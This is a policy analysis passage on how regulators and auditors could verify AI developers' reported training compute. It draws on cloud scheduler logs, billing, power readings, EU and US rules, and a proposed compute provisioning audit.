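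The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the Commission's rules for evaluating models. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a web page from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The Commission can request a model's source code and parameters, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. An evaluation can check compliance, so it could in principle extend to a compute figure. But the listed forms of access concern the model as it is now, and its training may have finished months earlier on other machines. Anthropic also cannot grant access it does not have, such as a login to the servers that host its AWS instances.

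The rules on outside experts are stricter than the arrangements under which Google and AWS hired NCC Group. The Commission chooses the experts and must consider any shared ownership or staff, and any contracts with the developer or another model provider over at least the previous 12 months. Google and Amazon both provide models, so in a case about Claude the Commission would have to consider an expert's recent work for either company.

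### Rules in the United States

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came closer to making cloud operators report. It called for them to check the identity of foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. It also set a reporting threshold for clusters with fast networking at 10^20 operations per second, which about 21,700 Ironwood chips would reach in 8-bit arithmetic.

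Ansari concludes that the order showed that cloud reporting was workable, though nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if someone tried to cheat. Even that seems generous, because the Commerce Department had proposed rules on customer checks but had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of advanced chips when that use threatened national security or foreign policy. The department can already put conditions on cloud use in an export licence. Americans may also need a licence to help companies based in certain embargoed countries train a model if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction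 or military intelligence.

These powers concern who uses the chips and for what purpose. The department also requires some foreign data centres that receive chips under a special authorisation to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Those logs can help it find missing chips, but they do not record how much computing the chips did.

State law can also require outside audits, as Illinois's SB 315 does. An audit would help verify a compute figure only if it covered that figure and the auditor could check it against something other than the developer's estimate. The right to inspect a developer's records does not automatically extend to its cloud operator's records.

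### The compute provisioning audit

The proposal closest to an audit of the operator's records is Avellar and Grunewald's "compute provisioning audit", published in August 2026 and designed for export controls. For example, the United States might let a foreign cloud company buy advanced chips on condition that it limits the computing it sells to customers outside the country, and the audit would check whether it had kept to the limit. The audit could cover only large customers in high-risk places.

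Avellar and Grunewald assign all four steps to the cloud operator. The table's right-hand column shows what an independent auditor could do at each step.

| Step | What the operator does | What an independent auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gathers allocation logs and billing or usage records for each customer, plus utilisation or power readings if available | Copy the records directly from the operator's systems |
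| Compute accounting | Calculates each customer's total in FLOP | Repeat the calculation and test the utilisation figure |
| Aggregation | Adds up each customer's jobs and compares the result with the chip-hours billed | Also compare it with payments and electricity use |
| Reporting | Sends the totals and supporting records to the government or an accredited auditor twice a year | Pick entries at random and ask for the evidence behind them |

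The proposal therefore relies more on companies' own reports than on inspections. Avellar and Grunewald wanted methods that the Commerce Department could introduce within about a year without hiring many more people, so they leave much of the work to private companies. Some of their other proposals, such as visits to data centres, give the main role to inspectors or auditors, but the United States does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

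They rate the audit's effectiveness as medium, meaning it would provide meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it. The ratings reflect their own judgement, not tests. The adversaries they had in mind were state-linked organisations, companies that use shell firms to get chips, and brokers who sell to forbidden buyers. The rating is therefore of little use for judging whether the audit would catch an established cloud operator that falsifies its own usage records.

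The audit would be weakest for Gemini. Google would collect the logs, supply the utilisation metric and calculate the total, all for a model it had trained itself. Auditors also could not use billed chip-hours as a comparison, because there is no outside bill.

### What auditors already test in a cloud

Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts are free of significant errors. In a cloud business, they might sample invoices and trace each one back to the contract and the usage records, then forward to the customer's payment. They also reconcile totals, for example by checking that the revenue in the accounts matches the amounts billed. If they doubt a large balance, they can write to the customer and ask it to confirm the amount.

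All of this gives some assurance about the chip-hours that Anthropic buys, but very little about Gemini. In the earlier example of a false report, Google recorded half of its 20,000 training chips as serving users. That would put 14.4 million chip-hours in the wrong category, worth about $14 million at $1 each. Alphabet earns over $100 billion a year before tax, and auditors often treat errors below about 5% of pre-tax profit as too small to matter. The error also would not change Alphabet's total costs.

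Security audits focus on controls, the procedures that prevent mistakes and unauthorised changes. Google Cloud and AWS both pay accounting firms for SOC 2 reports, a standard type of review that business customers often request. The auditor might pick 25 changes made to an important system over several months and check that someone other than the programmer approved each one. The operator describes the system and decides which services the review covers.

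A SOC 2 review could make a compute figure more credible if it covered the usage records. SOC 2 has an optional part, processing integrity, on whether a system handles data completely and accurately. An auditor could use it to test whether an engineer at Google could change an allocation record without leaving a trace.

But internal controls work best against employees who break the rules. Auditing standards warn that senior managers can override controls by telling staff to ignore them. A regulator worried about a decision by Google's management would therefore need evidence that doesn't come from Google's own controls.

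### What a compute audit would add

A compute auditor would start with the scheduler's raw logs of which job had which chips and when, not Google's summary of them. The auditor could add up the chip-hours independently and check that every chip in the inventory appeared in the logs at all times, including when it was idle or broken.

Google could also send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, so that the auditor would notice if Google later changed an entry. Google could still enter false data on the day, but it would have to decide to cheat while training was under way, perhaps before it knew how close the final total would be to a threshold.

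The auditor would then compare the logs with records kept for other purposes. These would include invoices and payments for rented chips, and might include repair records and the number of user requests supposedly handled for chips that run Gemini. Electricity readings could show whether chips recorded as idle were busy.

Surprise sampling would make it practical to check a very large fleet. Financial auditors sometimes give every dollar in the accounts the same chance of selection, so that large items are more likely to come up. A compute auditor could do the same with chip-hours. Google's TPUs are equivalent to about 1.6 million Ironwood chips, or about 2.3 billion chip-hours in 60 days. The 14.4 million false chip-hours in the example would be about 0.6% of that total, so a random sample of about 490 chip-hours would have a 95% chance of including at least one false one.

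Recognising the false entry is the difficult part. If the auditor sees only the label "inference" in Google's scheduler, the false entry will look the same as the other 489. For each entry, the auditor would need to see the program that ran, or rerun some of the requests the chip is supposed to have answered. Surprise visits would help because the auditor could look at a job while it was running. Google could pause a training run during the visit, but the power readings would then show thousands of chips going idle at once.

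The auditor would also need a legal right to enter. European financial law has a precedent. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required a bank's contract with a cloud company for critical work to give the bank, its auditors and its regulator the right to inspect the cloud company. European supervisors can also directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical, and in November 2025 they designated the European cloud businesses of Google and Amazon.

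Lawmakers could require the same kind of clause in contracts for large training runs. That would give a regulator access to the records Google and Amazon keep about Anthropic. No such contract exists for Gemini, so the law would have to give the regulator direct access to Google's records.

### Confidentiality and trade secrets

Google and Amazon have good reasons to resist giving outsiders this much access. A leaked log of Anthropic's chip use could reveal its training plans, and other customers might then hesitate to rent from the same cloud. AWS has promised customers that its staff cannot look inside their instances, so requiring it to collect utilisation readings from inside them could weaken one of its main selling points.

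Heim and colleagues recognise that more oversight could make it harder for US cloud companies to sell abroad, especially to foreign governments, and could push developers towards countries with looser rules. They therefore argue for international coordination and for limiting oversight to the largest customers.

The chipmakers also have secrets to protect. Detailed records would show how many TPUs Google has, how often they fail and how efficiently they run. Competitors could use this information to estimate Google's costs, and customers could use it to negotiate lower prices.

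The European Commission's procedures give a cloud operator's business secrets some protection. A developer facing a fine has a right to see the evidence, but the Commission can remove business secrets from the developer's copy. Only named outside lawyers and experts may see the full documents, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them. If Google supplied records for a case against Anthropic, Anthropic's own staff would not see Google's secrets. Google might still hesitate to supply the records voluntarily, because a company that volunteers documents agrees to disclosure on these terms.

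An auditor could reduce the risk further by reading the logs on Google's premises and giving the regulator only the total and a list of discrepancies. That would be enough for routine checks, but to impose a fine, the regulator would need to keep the underlying records as evidence.

Customer confidentiality is no reason to withhold the records for Gemini, since Google is its own customer. Google's trade secrets still need protection, but Alphabet's financial auditors already see sensitive information every year under a duty to keep it confidential. The bigger change for Google would be having a regulator, rather than Alphabet, choose the auditor.
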